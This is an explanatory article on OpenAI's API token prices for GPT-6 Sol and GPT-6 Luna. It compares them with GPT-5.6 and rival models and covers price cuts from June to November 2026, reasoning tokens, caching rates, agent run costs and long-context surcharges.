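# GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna API prices compared with GPT-5.6 and with rival models

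## How OpenAI charges for its models by the token

OpenAI released the large language models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. It bills developers by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a word. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens, which the developer sends, and $10 per million output tokens, which the model generates. This pair of rates is usually written as $2/$10. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10/$0.50. Franzen (2026) reported in VentureBeat on launch day, in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, that both models cost at most half of what OpenAI was then charging for their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

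These prices are for OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which lets other programs use its models. For example, a firm's tool for summarising contracts sends each contract and an instruction to OpenAI's servers and specifies which model to use. The servers run the model and return the summary, and OpenAI adds the tokens to the firm's bill. People who use ChatGPT on a monthly plan don't pay by the token, but OpenAI charges ChatGPT Enterprise customers on token-based agreements the same $2/$10 and $0.10/$0.50 as API customers.

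### Tokens, input and output

In English, a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. A million tokens is therefore about 750,000 words, the length of seven or eight novels. The ratio varies by language, and a capital letter or leading space can change how a word is split. Models can also split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a million tokens may hold noticeably more text on one company's model than on another's.

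Input is everything the developer's software sends, which is usually much more than the question. It can include standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, attached files and images, and descriptions of the tools the model may use. Output is what the model generates in response. A developer can measure the input exactly before sending it but can't know the length of the output in advance.

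On all three GPT-6 models on OpenAI's September price list, an output token costs five times as much as an input token. The usual engineering explanation is that a model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel, which keeps the chips busy, but must generate its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. At every step, the hardware must fetch the model's parameters from memory again. Providers reduce this overhead by serving many customers at once, but an output token still occupies the hardware for longer. The exact multiple is partly a commercial choice. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, it set the output price at six times the input price for every model.

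### Reasoning tokens and reasoning effort

Current OpenAI models can work through a problem before they answer by generating text that the customer does not see. OpenAI bills these reasoning tokens as output, at the full output rate. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, from earlier in the year, includes a sample usage record with 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning tokens. The visible answer was the remaining 162 tokens, or around 120 words, which is less than one-seventh of the billed output. At GPT-6 Sol's rates, the exchange would cost about 1.2 cents, compared with about 0.2 cents without the reasoning.

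A model may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the difficulty of the problem. Developers can cap the total output, but if the cap is too low, the model may be cut off while reasoning, and the customer pays for the input and reasoning without getting an answer. OpenAI recommends that developers starting out leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. Using all 25,000 would cost 25 cents on GPT-6 Sol and a little over one cent on GPT-6 Luna.

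The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model reasons, and its levels are none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can both be set to none, which suits jobs such as classification where speed matters most. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the family, starts at low. Raising the effort doesn't change the price per token, but it can greatly increase the number of tokens used. The developer Simon Willison asked the GPT-5.6 models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, using the same prompt at their various effort settings. The cost varied widely with the model and the setting, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026).

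### Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna

OpenAI introduced its current naming system with GPT-5.6. The number gives the generation and the word gives the capability tier, and OpenAI can update each tier on its own schedule, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The two generations do not match exactly. The release dates below come from endoflife.date, a site that tracks software release and retirement dates.

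| Tier | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 | Work OpenAI aims the current tier at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | none | 3 September 2026 | the most demanding reasoning, coding and professional work |
| Sol | 9 July 2026 (flagship) | 22 September 2026 | complex work at a lower cost than Astra |
| Terra | 9 July 2026 | none; next release was GPT-6.1 Terra, 26 October 2026 | visual reasoning, computer use, clear writing |
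| Luna | 9 July 2026 | 22 September 2026 | focused tasks in high volume |

Sol was the top tier in GPT-5.6 but is the second tier in GPT-6, because OpenAI put Astra above it. Comparing GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol therefore means comparing a mid-priced model with a former flagship. Franzen reports that both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna beat their predecessors on benchmarks, so Sol's lower price does not appear to reflect a weaker model. Terra can't be compared in this way because OpenAI never released a GPT-6 Terra.

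OpenAI's recommended uses for Sol and Luna have changed along with the ranking. In August, OpenAI's *Models*, its catalogue for developers, recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to anyone unsure where to begin and GPT-5.6 Luna for high-volume work where cost mattered. At the September launch, OpenAI aimed GPT-6 Sol at complex, repeated work such as building software features, reviewing code, debugging and analysing data. It aimed GPT-6 Luna at tightly defined jobs such as summarising documents, extracting facts from them and answering straightforward questions. endoflife.date lists GPT-6 Luna as OpenAI's recommended replacement for the once-prominent GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and GPT-6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5.1.

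By November, OpenAI's general developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, recommended GPT-6.1 Sol in place of GPT-6 Sol, along with the original GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. It charges $2/$10 for both newer Sol models, the same rate it introduced with GPT-6 Sol.

### The charging formula

The bill for a request is the sum, over each kind of token, of the number used multiplied by its rate:

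charge = (input tokens ÷ 1,000,000) × input rate + (output tokens ÷ 1,000,000) × output rate

OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output tokens. It charges a separate, lower rate for prompt text it has already stored from an earlier request, and it adds surcharges to some requests.

With no stored text and no surcharge, a request with 100,000 input tokens (about the length of a short novel) and 20,000 output tokens costs $0.40 on GPT-6 Sol. The input costs $0.20, at $2 per million tokens, and the output costs $0.20, at $10 per million. The same request costs $0.02 on GPT-6 Luna, split equally between input and output. It would cost $2 on GPT-6 Astra, which charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

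Output is a sixth of the tokens in this request but half of the charge. If a higher effort setting doubled the output to 40,000 tokens, the GPT-6 Sol bill would rise from $0.40 to $0.60 with the same prompt and published prices.

The imbalance is greater in agentic coding, where a model works through a programming job in many steps and software resends the accumulated history at each one. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the spending on such runs at the list prices of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. At low effort, output was 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the spending. At max effort, it was 2.5% of the tokens and half of the spending. Nearly all the remaining spending was on stored input, which is cheap per token but builds up over the many steps. Applying GPT-6 Sol's rates to the same mix of tokens gives the same split to within rounding, excluding OpenAI's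 initial charge for storing text.

Charges of a few cents add up quickly for heavy users. OpenAI says that its median researcher now uses more than $600 of tokens a day at API prices, and that researchers at the 90th percentile use $7,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices*). At GPT-6 Sol's rates, $600 would pay for 1,500 requests of the size in the example.

### Token price, request cost and task cost

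News reports about the launch tend to confuse three quantities. The token price is the published rate, such as $2/$10. The cost of a request is what the formula gives for a single exchange with the model. The cost of a finished task is the total for all the requests it took, including failed steps and retries.

Price per token and cost per task are easy to confuse, as two figures for GPT-6 Luna show. Franzen calculated that its output rate was 58.3% below that of GPT-5.6 Luna, and Pogorelec reported the next day that it cut the cost per task by 58%. Anyone can check the fall in the output rate against two price lists. The fall in cost per task is OpenAI's own result on AutomationBench, a benchmark of office workflows, with Luna at high effort, and it could differ on another benchmark or at another setting.

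OpenAI has been encouraging customers to think about cost per task. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, argued that token pricing "doesn't make any sense" any more and that buyers want the price per task, as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He was selling an expensive model, which calls for some caution, but his reasoning holds up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, quoted in Willison (2026), found that Astra at max effort cost about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on its coding index. Astra's rates are 2.5 times the $4/$20 that OpenAI was charging for GPT-5.6 Sol in September, so Astra must have used far fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them. OpenAI itself reported a larger saving, with Astra costing about 57% less per completed software engineering task than its predecessor. The difference between these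 results suggests that cost per task depends heavily on who chooses the tasks.

A lower token price can lead to a higher bill. In an invented example, Model B costs half as much per token as Model A, but it produces longer reasoning and fails more often.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Token price | $4/$16 | $2/$8 |
| Input tokens per attempt | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Output tokens per attempt | 10,000 | 40,000 |
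| Cost of one attempt | $0.20 + $0.16 = $0.36 | $0.10 + $0.32 = $0.42 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 90% | 60% |
| Average cost of a finished task | $0.36 ÷ 0.9 = $0.40 | $0.42 ÷ 0.6 = $0.70 |

The extra reasoning alone makes an attempt on Model B about 17% more expensive, and the failures add more to the cost. If each attempt is one request and the customer retries until the job succeeds, the average number of attempts is one divided by the success rate. Model B then costs 75% more per finished task, even though its token price is half as high. This calculation excludes the time people spend identifying failed attempts, which in many offices would cost more than the tokens.

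By the same arithmetic, a model at half the rates saves money as long as it uses less than twice as many tokens, in the same mix, for the same result. GPT-6 Luna's rates are a twentieth of GPT-6 Sol's, so on a job that both can do, Sol is cheaper only if Luna uses more than twenty times as many tokens. Luna is therefore probably the cheaper choice for simple extraction or summarising.

Comparing prices between companies is even harder. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of how model prices have changed, points out that hidden reasoning and adjustable effort complicate comparisons by price per million tokens. Benchmark results partly avoid this problem by reporting cost per task, usually the total charge divided by the number of tasks in the test. That average normally includes tasks the model got wrong, so a model that gives up early can look cheap, and the figure means little without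 the model's score.

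## How far the prices fell, and from what starting point

OpenAI cut prices for the third time in eight weeks when it launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September. It had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% at the end of July and temporarily discounted GPT-5.6 Sol in August, so the size of the September cut depends on which earlier price is used for comparison. GPT-6 Sol costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol did the day before the launch, and a third to two-fifths as much as GPT-5.6 Sol did in June. The difference is larger for Luna, whose price fell by a little over half from the day before the launch and by about nine-tenths from June.

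### Prices from June to November 2026

The table gives the price of the newest model in each tier after each change.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Previewed GPT-5.6 | $5/$30 | $2.50/$15 | $1/$6 |
| 9 July | Opened GPT-5.6 to all developers | $5/$30 | $2.50/$15 | $1/$6 |
| 30 July | Cut GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | $5/$30 | $2/$12 | $0.20/$1.20 |
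| 21 August | Put GPT-5.6 Sol on a promotional price | $4/$20 | $2/$12 | $0.20/$1.20 |
| 22 September | Released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | $2/$10 | $2/$12 | $0.10/$0.50 |
| 29 September | Released GPT-6.1 Sol | $2/$10 | $2/$12 | $0.10/$0.50 |
| 26 October | Released GPT-6.1 Terra | $2/$10 | $1/$5 | $0.10/$0.50 |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Sol | $2/$10 | $1/$5 | $0.10/$0.50 |

When OpenAI published the June prices, it had limited the models to a small group of partners at the US government's request. Most developers first paid those prices in July. GPT-5.6 Sol then cost the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus for input tokens but more for output tokens, at $30 per million compared with $25, according to *better call sol the workhorse*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

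OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced the first cuts three weeks after the general release. This was unusually early, since price cuts often come months after a model launches (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*). Luna's price fell by 80% and Terra's by 20%. Sol kept its price and gained a faster mode that costs twice as much and runs up to 2.5 times as fast. For paid subscribers, the same work on Luna and Terra also began to use fewer credits.

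OpenAI then cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol on 21 August. Amazon, which resells OpenAI's models through its Bedrock cloud service, announced the new rate the same day. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) gives the reductions as 20% on input and 33.3% on output. Headlines emphasized the smaller figure. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for frontier GPT-5.6 Sol model* (2026) put the cut at more than 20%, and the thread on OpenAI's developer forum had "20% price reduction" in its title. The price of a request with 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens fell by 27%, from $1.10 to $0.80.

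In July and August OpenAI cut the prices of models that developers were already using, so their bills fell automatically. The lower September rates applied only to the new GPT-6 models, and GPT-5.6 stayed on sale at its old rates. Some weeks later, after the release of GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI's rate card for business customers still listed GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20/$1.20. A firm still using the older Luna was paying at least twice the GPT-6 rate for what Franzen's launch report described as the weaker model.

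### The cut against each baseline

Each percentage cut in the next table is the drop in price divided by the old price. The table measures the cuts from GPT-5.6's launch prices and from the prices OpenAI was charging for it just before 22 September. The last two rows use the same sample request as before.

| | GPT-5.6 at launch | GPT-5.6 in September | GPT-6 | Cut from launch | Cut from September |
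|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, input | $5 | $4 | $2 | 60% | 50% |
| Sol, output | $30 | $20 | $10 | 66.7% | 50% |
| Luna, input | $1 | $0.20 | $0.10 | 90% | 50% |
| Luna, output | $6 | $1.20 | $0.50 | 91.7% | 58.3% |
| Sol, sample request | $1.10 | $0.80 | $0.40 | 63.6% | 50% |
| Luna, sample request | $0.22 | $0.044 | $0.02 | 90.9% | 54.5% |

Luna's input rate fell by 80% in July and by another 50% in September. The September cut applied to the already reduced price, so the two cuts together lowered the rate by 90% from launch.

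Most of Luna's price drop came before GPT-6 existed. Its output rate fell by $5.50 between June and September, with $4.80 of that on 30 July. Sol's output rate fell by $20, half in August and half in September.

Output prices fell further than input prices from the GPT-5.6 launch to GPT-6 because OpenAI lowered the ratio of output price to input price from six-to-one to five-to-one. Luna's input price fell by half and, with the lower ratio, its output price fell by 58.3%. Sol had already moved to five-to-one with the August promotion, so its input and output prices fell by the same percentage in September.

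A customer's saving on Luna therefore depends on the mix of input and output tokens. A job that sends long documents and gets back one-word labels saves close to 50% compared with GPT-5.6 Luna's September price. A job that generates long answers or a lot of reasoning from a short prompt saves close to 58%. On Sol the saving is 50% for any mix, if the new model uses as many tokens as the old one.

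### The "50% lower" headline

Several outlets gave the September cut as a single number. In Pogorelec's headline, both models arrived with "50% lower API prices". Compared with the previous day's rates, that figure is exactly right for Sol and for Luna's input, but too low for Luna's output. It is too low for every rate when compared with GPT-5.6's launch prices.

The 50% figure came from OpenAI. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement on Newsroom America, gives the baseline as "GPT-5.6 promotional pricing". OpenAI could have advertised much larger cuts by comparing with June prices instead. "Promotional" is a loose description for Luna, though, because OpenAI's price list attached a promotional notice to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the July post gave no end date for Luna's lower rate.

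As the story spread, reports tended to omit the baseline. The News International's *OpenAI cuts API prices in half for GPT-6 Sol, Luna models* (2026) reported that access to "the 6 series" cost half as much as the 5.6 series. That is wrong for the series as a whole, because GPT-6 Astra costs $10/$50. In July, OpenAI's most capable generally available model was GPT-5.6 Sol at $5/$30, so a customer who always buys the best model saw the input rate double and the output rate rise by two-thirds. The later GPT-6.2 Astra is cheaper, at $8/$40, but still costs more than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

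The September prices are the right baseline for a firm working out how much its next bill would fall if it switched models on 22 September. The launch prices are better for measuring how quickly this class of model became cheaper, but GPT-5.6 Luna was generally available at its launch price of $1/$6 for only 21 days, so few developers can have built a year's budget around that price.

The two models arguably need different starting points, because Sol's $4/$20 was a temporary price, with a standing price of $5/$30, while Luna's $0.20/$1.20 had no end date. Comparing only prices without an end date makes Sol's cut the larger one, at 60% on input and 66.7% on output, against 50% and 58.3% for Luna. This is probably the most useful comparison for a customer planning beyond November.

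### Promotional and permanent prices

A promotional price is a reduced rate that the provider guarantees only until a stated date. OpenAI promised $4/$20 for GPT-5.6 Sol "at least through November 21, 2026", but it didn't commit to raising the price afterwards or specify what the next price would be. By contrast, Google published both the launch rate for its Gemini 4 Argon model and the date on which that rate would double.

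VeitB (2026) posted the August announcement on OpenAI's forum in *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol*, and within hours a user asked what would happen to the price after three months. OpenAI gave no official answer. Another user, _j, thought it logical to assume the standard price would return, but added that OpenAI had left itself room to extend the discount and might release a new model by November. A third user expected the discount to stay for the same reason. The new model came out 32 days into the promotion.

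It is unclear what GPT-5.6 Sol has cost since 21 November. OpenAI's autumn rate card listed it at $4/$20 and repeated that this price was guaranteed until that date. *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (Willison, 2026) still listed it at $4/$20 on 17 November, four days before the guarantee ended. If that rate still applies, OpenAI's current Sol model costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the old rate of $5/$30 has returned, the current model is 60% cheaper on input and 66.7% cheaper on output, and GPT-5.6 Sol has become considerably more expensive to keep using.

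This hardly matters to most developers, who can switch to a newer and cheaper Sol, but it matters more to some business customers. At the time of the autumn rate card, GPT-5.6 Sol was the default model in ChatGPT's add-ons for Word, Excel and PowerPoint where it was available, and the only model with a listed price for Workspace Agents, a ChatGPT feature for businesses. Customers on token-based contracts who used those features were paying GPT-5.6 Sol's rates.

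The GPT-6 rates have no such date. Franzen reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat they were permanent, and neither promotional nor introductory. "Permanent" is best read as "without a planned end", since this was a statement to a reporter and OpenAI has changed list prices quickly before. It revised GPT-5.6 Luna's three weeks after general release. That revision was a cut, as were OpenAI's other changes to GPT-5.6 list prices between June and September. Customers relying on the GPT-6 rates face some risk of an increase, but less than those who relied on the August promotion.

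OpenAI has kept to these prices so far. Seven days after the launch, it replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol as its main Sol model, at the same $2/$10 but with a larger discount on cached input. GPT-6 Sol remained available, and still powered the ordinary chat version of GPT-6 in ChatGPT when OpenAI published its autumn rate card. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, again at $2/$10.

GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same as its predecessor but performs differently. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it scored 57 on the firm's composite benchmark, two points higher than its predecessor. It scored three points lower on the firm's coding agent index, mainly because of a 14-point drop on one question-answering test, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. Customers who use Sol mainly for programming may therefore have got slightly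 worse performance.

Luna has been more stable. OpenAI released new versions of Terra, Sol and Astra in October and November but not of Luna, and in mid-November Willison still listed the original GPT-6 Luna at $0.10/$0.50. By then, that price had lasted longer than GPT-5.6 Luna's launch price.

### Terra between Luna and Sol

OpenAI left Terra out of the September launch, and for about five weeks GPT-6 Sol cost less than GPT-5.6 Terra, even though Terra is the tier below Sol. Both had an input rate of $2, but Sol's output rate was $10, 16.7% lower than Terra's $12. The sample request cost $0.44 on GPT-5.6 Terra and $0.40 on GPT-6 Sol.

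On token price alone, developers had no reason to start a new project on GPT-5.6 Terra. They might have preferred it for speed, or because it used fewer tokens on a particular job. At these rates, Terra would have needed about 9% fewer tokens than GPT-6 Sol, in the same mix as the sample request, to cost the same.

GPT-6.1 Terra restored the price order of the tiers on 26 October, at $1/$5. That is 50% less on input and 58.3% less on output than GPT-5.6 Terra cost after July, the same percentages as Luna's September cut. Compared with the launch price of $2.50/$15, the reductions are 60% and 66.7%, matching Sol's about a month earlier.

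OpenAI's Ted Sanders described the new Terra on Hacker News as a midrange choice for developers who want something cheaper than Sol but a lot smarter than Luna. He thought it was probably better than Sol at technical communication, similar but much faster at vision and computer use, and a bit worse at most other things. Willison, who quoted the comment, found Terra harder to place than Sol or Luna because it is neither the cheapest nor the most expensive.

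Sol and Terra also became more expensive relative to Luna. In June, Sol cost five times as much per token as Luna, and Terra two and a half times as much. By the end of October, Sol cost 20 times as much as Luna, and Terra ten times as much. Using a larger model than a simple job needs now costs fewer dollars than it did in June, but a higher multiple of Luna's price.

### Why OpenAI cut its prices

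OpenAI attributes the September price cuts to improvements in caching and in inference (running a trained model to produce answers). Many reporters and analysts have pointed to competition. The two explanations are based on different kinds of evidence.

The most detailed evidence for OpenAI's account comes from its July post on the first round of cuts. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, working autonomously in a process led by people, had rewritten and optimised its production kernels, the core code that runs a model's calculations on chips. This helped to reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. Willison (2026), in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, quotes the company's engineers on the method. Chips can sit idle while data moves through memory or while one operation waits for another, and GPT-5.6 Sol found calculations that the system could do in advance, skip or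 run in parallel.

The model also designed and ran hundreds of experiments on token generation, which raised its efficiency by more than 15%. According to an announcement quoted in VeitB's thread, the gain came from improved speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. This is faster than generating the tokens one at a time.

The main published figure for September concerns caching. GitHub, the code-hosting company, reported that OpenAI's changes had more than halved the share of prompt tokens that needed fresh processing, across billions of requests. The figure comes from a large customer's real traffic, although OpenAI chose to publicise it. Caching can explain only part of the price cut, because output rates fell by at least as much as input rates. It saves work on reading prompts but does little to reduce the cost of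 generating an answer. The rest would have to come from better inference or from models designed to be cheaper to run. Neither Franzen's report nor Newsroom America's summary includes a serving-cost figure from OpenAI for GPT-6 Sol or Luna.

If the two gains in the July figures were separate and applied in full to every token, they would together have lowered OpenAI's costs by about 30%. That is more than enough to cover Terra's 20% price cut in July, but not Luna's 80% cut. If Luna's costs fell by 30% and its new price of $1.20 per million output tokens still covered them, serving a million output tokens cost at most about $1.70 at launch, when customers paid $6. So either Luna had a very wide margin at launch, its costs fell by much more than the published figures, or OpenAI was willing to sell it at a loss. The first seems most likely, but OpenAI doesn't publish its costs by model.

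Competition is one possible explanation for the price cuts. Axios reported in July that cheaper open-weight models from China, which anyone can download and run, had increased the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices, and that customers had lately seemed much more interested in price. Moyo (2026), in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war*, also described the July cuts as coming amid growing competition over the cost of AI for businesses. Reuters linked the August promotion to competition from Anthropic and Chinese models. At the July release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had "heard enterprises on their concerns about AI costs".

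At launch, GPT-5.6 Luna's input rate was the same as that of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model at the time. After the July cut, it was a fifth of Haiku's rate, and Luna also cost less than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Willison moved a public demonstration site from the Google model to Luna, a small example of what OpenAI could gain from the cut.

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The News International put the gap at 90 minutes, while Willison put it at about an hour and called the releases "a new price war". Anthropic had priced Opus 5.5 tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional rate, and GPT-6 Sol launched at half that rate.

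The 90-minute gap suggests that OpenAI was watching its rival when it chose the hour of the launch. The gap is much weaker evidence of how OpenAI arrived at $2/$10, because it had already built both models by then and had probably settled their prices too.

The pattern of the cuts is stronger evidence that competition influenced the prices. In July, OpenAI described efficiency gains across the GPT-5.6 family, but it cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, and left Sol's unchanged. A general fall in costs would not by itself explain such uneven cuts, but concern about cheap rivals could, since they probably compete most directly with Luna. The August promotion also suggests a commercial motive. Its three-month limit must have been a commercial decision, because software improvements don't expire.

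The companies also appear to have been watching each other's prices since September. Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 5.5 in October at GPT-6 Luna's short-prompt rates, and Meta did the same with its small model, Muse Ember, in November. Anthropic then priced Claude Fable 5.2 at $8/$40, and a week later OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same price. These matches are unlikely to be the result of the companies having identical costs.

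OpenAI's explanation could still be true. Lower costs allow a company to charge less without losing money, and competition gives it a reason to do so rather than keep the savings as profit. In *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*, Constellation Research expected open models to put pressure on the leading labs' prices, and thought those labs could use their infrastructure as a defence if they kept making it more efficient. On that view, OpenAI works on efficiency partly so that it can afford a price war.

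GPT-5.6 Sol's price is the clearest example of OpenAI choosing when to pass on savings, and for how long. OpenAI announced the 20% fall in serving costs on 29 July but left Sol at $5/$30 the next day. Three weeks later it cited efficiency again and discounted Sol, but only as a promotion.

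## What a request costs with caching, long prompts and discounts

The rates of $2/$10 for GPT-6 Sol and $0.10/$0.50 for GPT-6 Luna apply to new text in a prompt of moderate length, processed at standard speed. Many requests don't meet all of these conditions. At the September launch, a million input tokens on GPT-6 Sol cost from $0.10 to $10, depending on whether OpenAI had already stored the text, how long the prompt was and how fast the customer wanted the answer.

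### OpenAI's full price list

The table compares GPT-6 rates from OpenAI's late-September price list with GPT-5.6 rates from OpenAI's August list. All prices are per million tokens.

| Rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $4 | $2 | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| Cached input | $0.40 | $0.20 | $0.02 | $0.01 |
| Cache write | $5 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $0.125 |
| Output | $20 | $10 | $1.20 | $0.50 |
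| Long-context input | $8 | $4 | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Long-context cached input | $0.80 | $0.40 | $0.04 | $0.02 |
| Long-context cache write | $10 | $5 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Long-context output | $30 | $15 | $1.80 | $0.75 |
| Batch or flex, input/output | $2/$10 | $1/$5 | $0.10/$0.60 | $0.05/$0.25 |
| Fast mode, input/output | $8/$40 | $4/$20 | $0.40/$2.40 | $0.20/$1.00 |

OpenAI used the same multipliers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Cached input costs a tenth of the ordinary input rate, and a cache write costs 1.25 times the ordinary rate. For long prompts, OpenAI doubles all input rates and multiplies the output rate by 1.5. Batch and flex processing, for work that can wait, halve every rate, and fast mode doubles every rate. Customers who require processing in a particular region pay 10% more.

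Every GPT-6 Sol rate, including those for cached text, long prompts and fast requests, is half the matching GPT-5.6 Sol rate, so the same token use costs half as much.

Luna's output rates fell further than its input rates, by 58.3% against 50%, which gives a simple formula for any mix:

saving on Luna = 50% + 8.3% × (output's share of the GPT-5.6 Luna bill)

The customer saves 51.7% if output made up 20% of the old bill, and 56.7% if it made up 80%. The saving depends on output's share of spending, which caching increases by making the input cheaper.

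### Cached input and cache writes

A model first processes every token of the prompt into intermediate results, which it then uses to generate its answer. Prompt caching stores those results. If a later request begins with the same text, the model can reuse them and process only what is new.

The match has to start at the first token, so if a developer changes one word in the middle of a stored prompt, everything after that word counts as new text. According to OpenAI's caching guide, the stored portion must be at least 1,024 tokens on GPT-5.6 and later models.

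OpenAI introduced the charge for cache writes with GPT-5.6 in June, in an announcement that Willison quotes. The write rate replaces the ordinary input rate and isn't an extra fee on top of it, so each input token falls under exactly one of three rates:

charge = (new input × input rate + cached input × cached rate + written input × write rate + output × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

By default, OpenAI stores a prompt up to the end of the latest suitable message, such as a user's question, so a long prompt that nobody reuses costs 25% more than the headline input rate. The sample request from earlier, with 100,000 input and 20,000 output tokens, costs $0.45 on GPT-6 Sol if OpenAI stores the whole prompt and $0.40 if it stores none. Developers can avoid the charge by choosing the storage points themselves and leaving one-off text out of the stored part.

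Caching saves money if a passage is reused even once. Writing a passage to the cache and reading it once costs 1.35 times its ordinary input price, compared with 2 times for processing it twice. Over ten requests, the passage costs 2.15 times its ordinary input price with caching and 10 times without. A firm that asks GPT-6 Sol ten questions about the same 50,000-token handbook pays about $0.22 for the handbook with caching and $1.00 without. If a developer isn't sure whether a second request will come, caching saves money on average when the chance of one is above about 28%.

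The stored text remains available at the cached rate for at least 30 minutes, and each read restarts that period. On 20 October OpenAI added a 12-hour option, which costs 2.5 times the input rate to write and pays for itself after two reuses. It suits a firm that consults the handbook once an hour. Over eight requests, the handbook would cost $0.32 with a 12-hour write and $0.80 with no caching. The default setting could cost the most, at $1.00, if the stored text expired between requests and OpenAI charged to write it every time.

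A prompt's opening must be at least 1,024 tokens long to be cached, so lengthening a shorter one can save money. OpenAI calculates that it does if ten requests share an opening of at least 221 tokens. The added text should be useful, such as more examples for the model to follow.

### What an agent run costs

Caching matters most for agents, whose software resends the history at every step. For example, if each of 40 steps adds 2,500 tokens to the history and generates 1,500 tokens of output, the run reads about 2 million tokens from the cache, writes 100,000 tokens to it and generates 60,000 tokens of output. Every prompt in this example is below the long-context limit.

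| | Cached input | Cache writes | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.80 | $0.50 | $1.20 | $2.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.40 | $0.25 | $0.60 | $1.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.04 | $0.025 | $0.072 | $0.137 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.02 | $0.0125 | $0.03 | $0.0625 |

The saving is 50% on Sol and 54.4% on Luna. Without caching, the run would cost $4.80 on GPT-6 Sol, almost four times as much as with it. For this kind of work, losing the cache would add more to a customer's bill than the September price cut took off.

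The GPT-5.6 Sol figure uses the promotional price, which OpenAI later extended to 30 November. If the regular rates of $5/$30 have since returned and the caching multipliers are the same, the run now costs about $3.43 on that model.

Cost grows faster than the number of steps. Doubling a run to 80 steps of the same size raises the bill on GPT-6 Sol from $1.25 to $3.28. The agent writes twice as much to the cache and generates twice as much output, but it rereads about four times as much, because the history it sends back is longer on average. Cached input rises from 32% of the cost to 48%.

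### Prompts above 272,000 tokens

OpenAI's *Changelog* gives standard prices for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on prompts of up to 272,000 input tokens, or roughly 200,000 words. Above that limit, higher long-context rates almost certainly apply to the entire request, including the first 272,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model pages for two close relatives, state that the higher rates apply "for the full request", and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the same limit and multipliers. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Sol*, a software directory's launch page, reports the same rule for the November model.

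The price therefore jumps when a prompt passes the limit. On GPT-6 Sol, 270,000 uncached input tokens cost $0.54 and 280,000 cost $1.12. The last 10,000 tokens add $0.58, which is 29 times their price at the ordinary rate. If OpenAI applied the higher rate only to the tokens above the limit, as with tax brackets, the longer prompt would cost about $0.58 in total. Output also becomes more expensive, with 20,000 tokens costing $0.20 after the shorter prompt and $0.30 after the longer one.

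The jump is large enough to cancel the September cut. A 280,000-token prompt costs $1.12 on GPT-6 Sol, slightly more than the $1.08 that a 270,000-token prompt cost on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Splitting a long document between two requests keeps each below the limit. Two prompts of 140,000 tokens each cost a total of $0.56 on GPT-6 Sol, half the price of a single 280,000-token prompt. But neither request contains the whole document, so the model could miss a contradiction between two clauses 300 pages apart.

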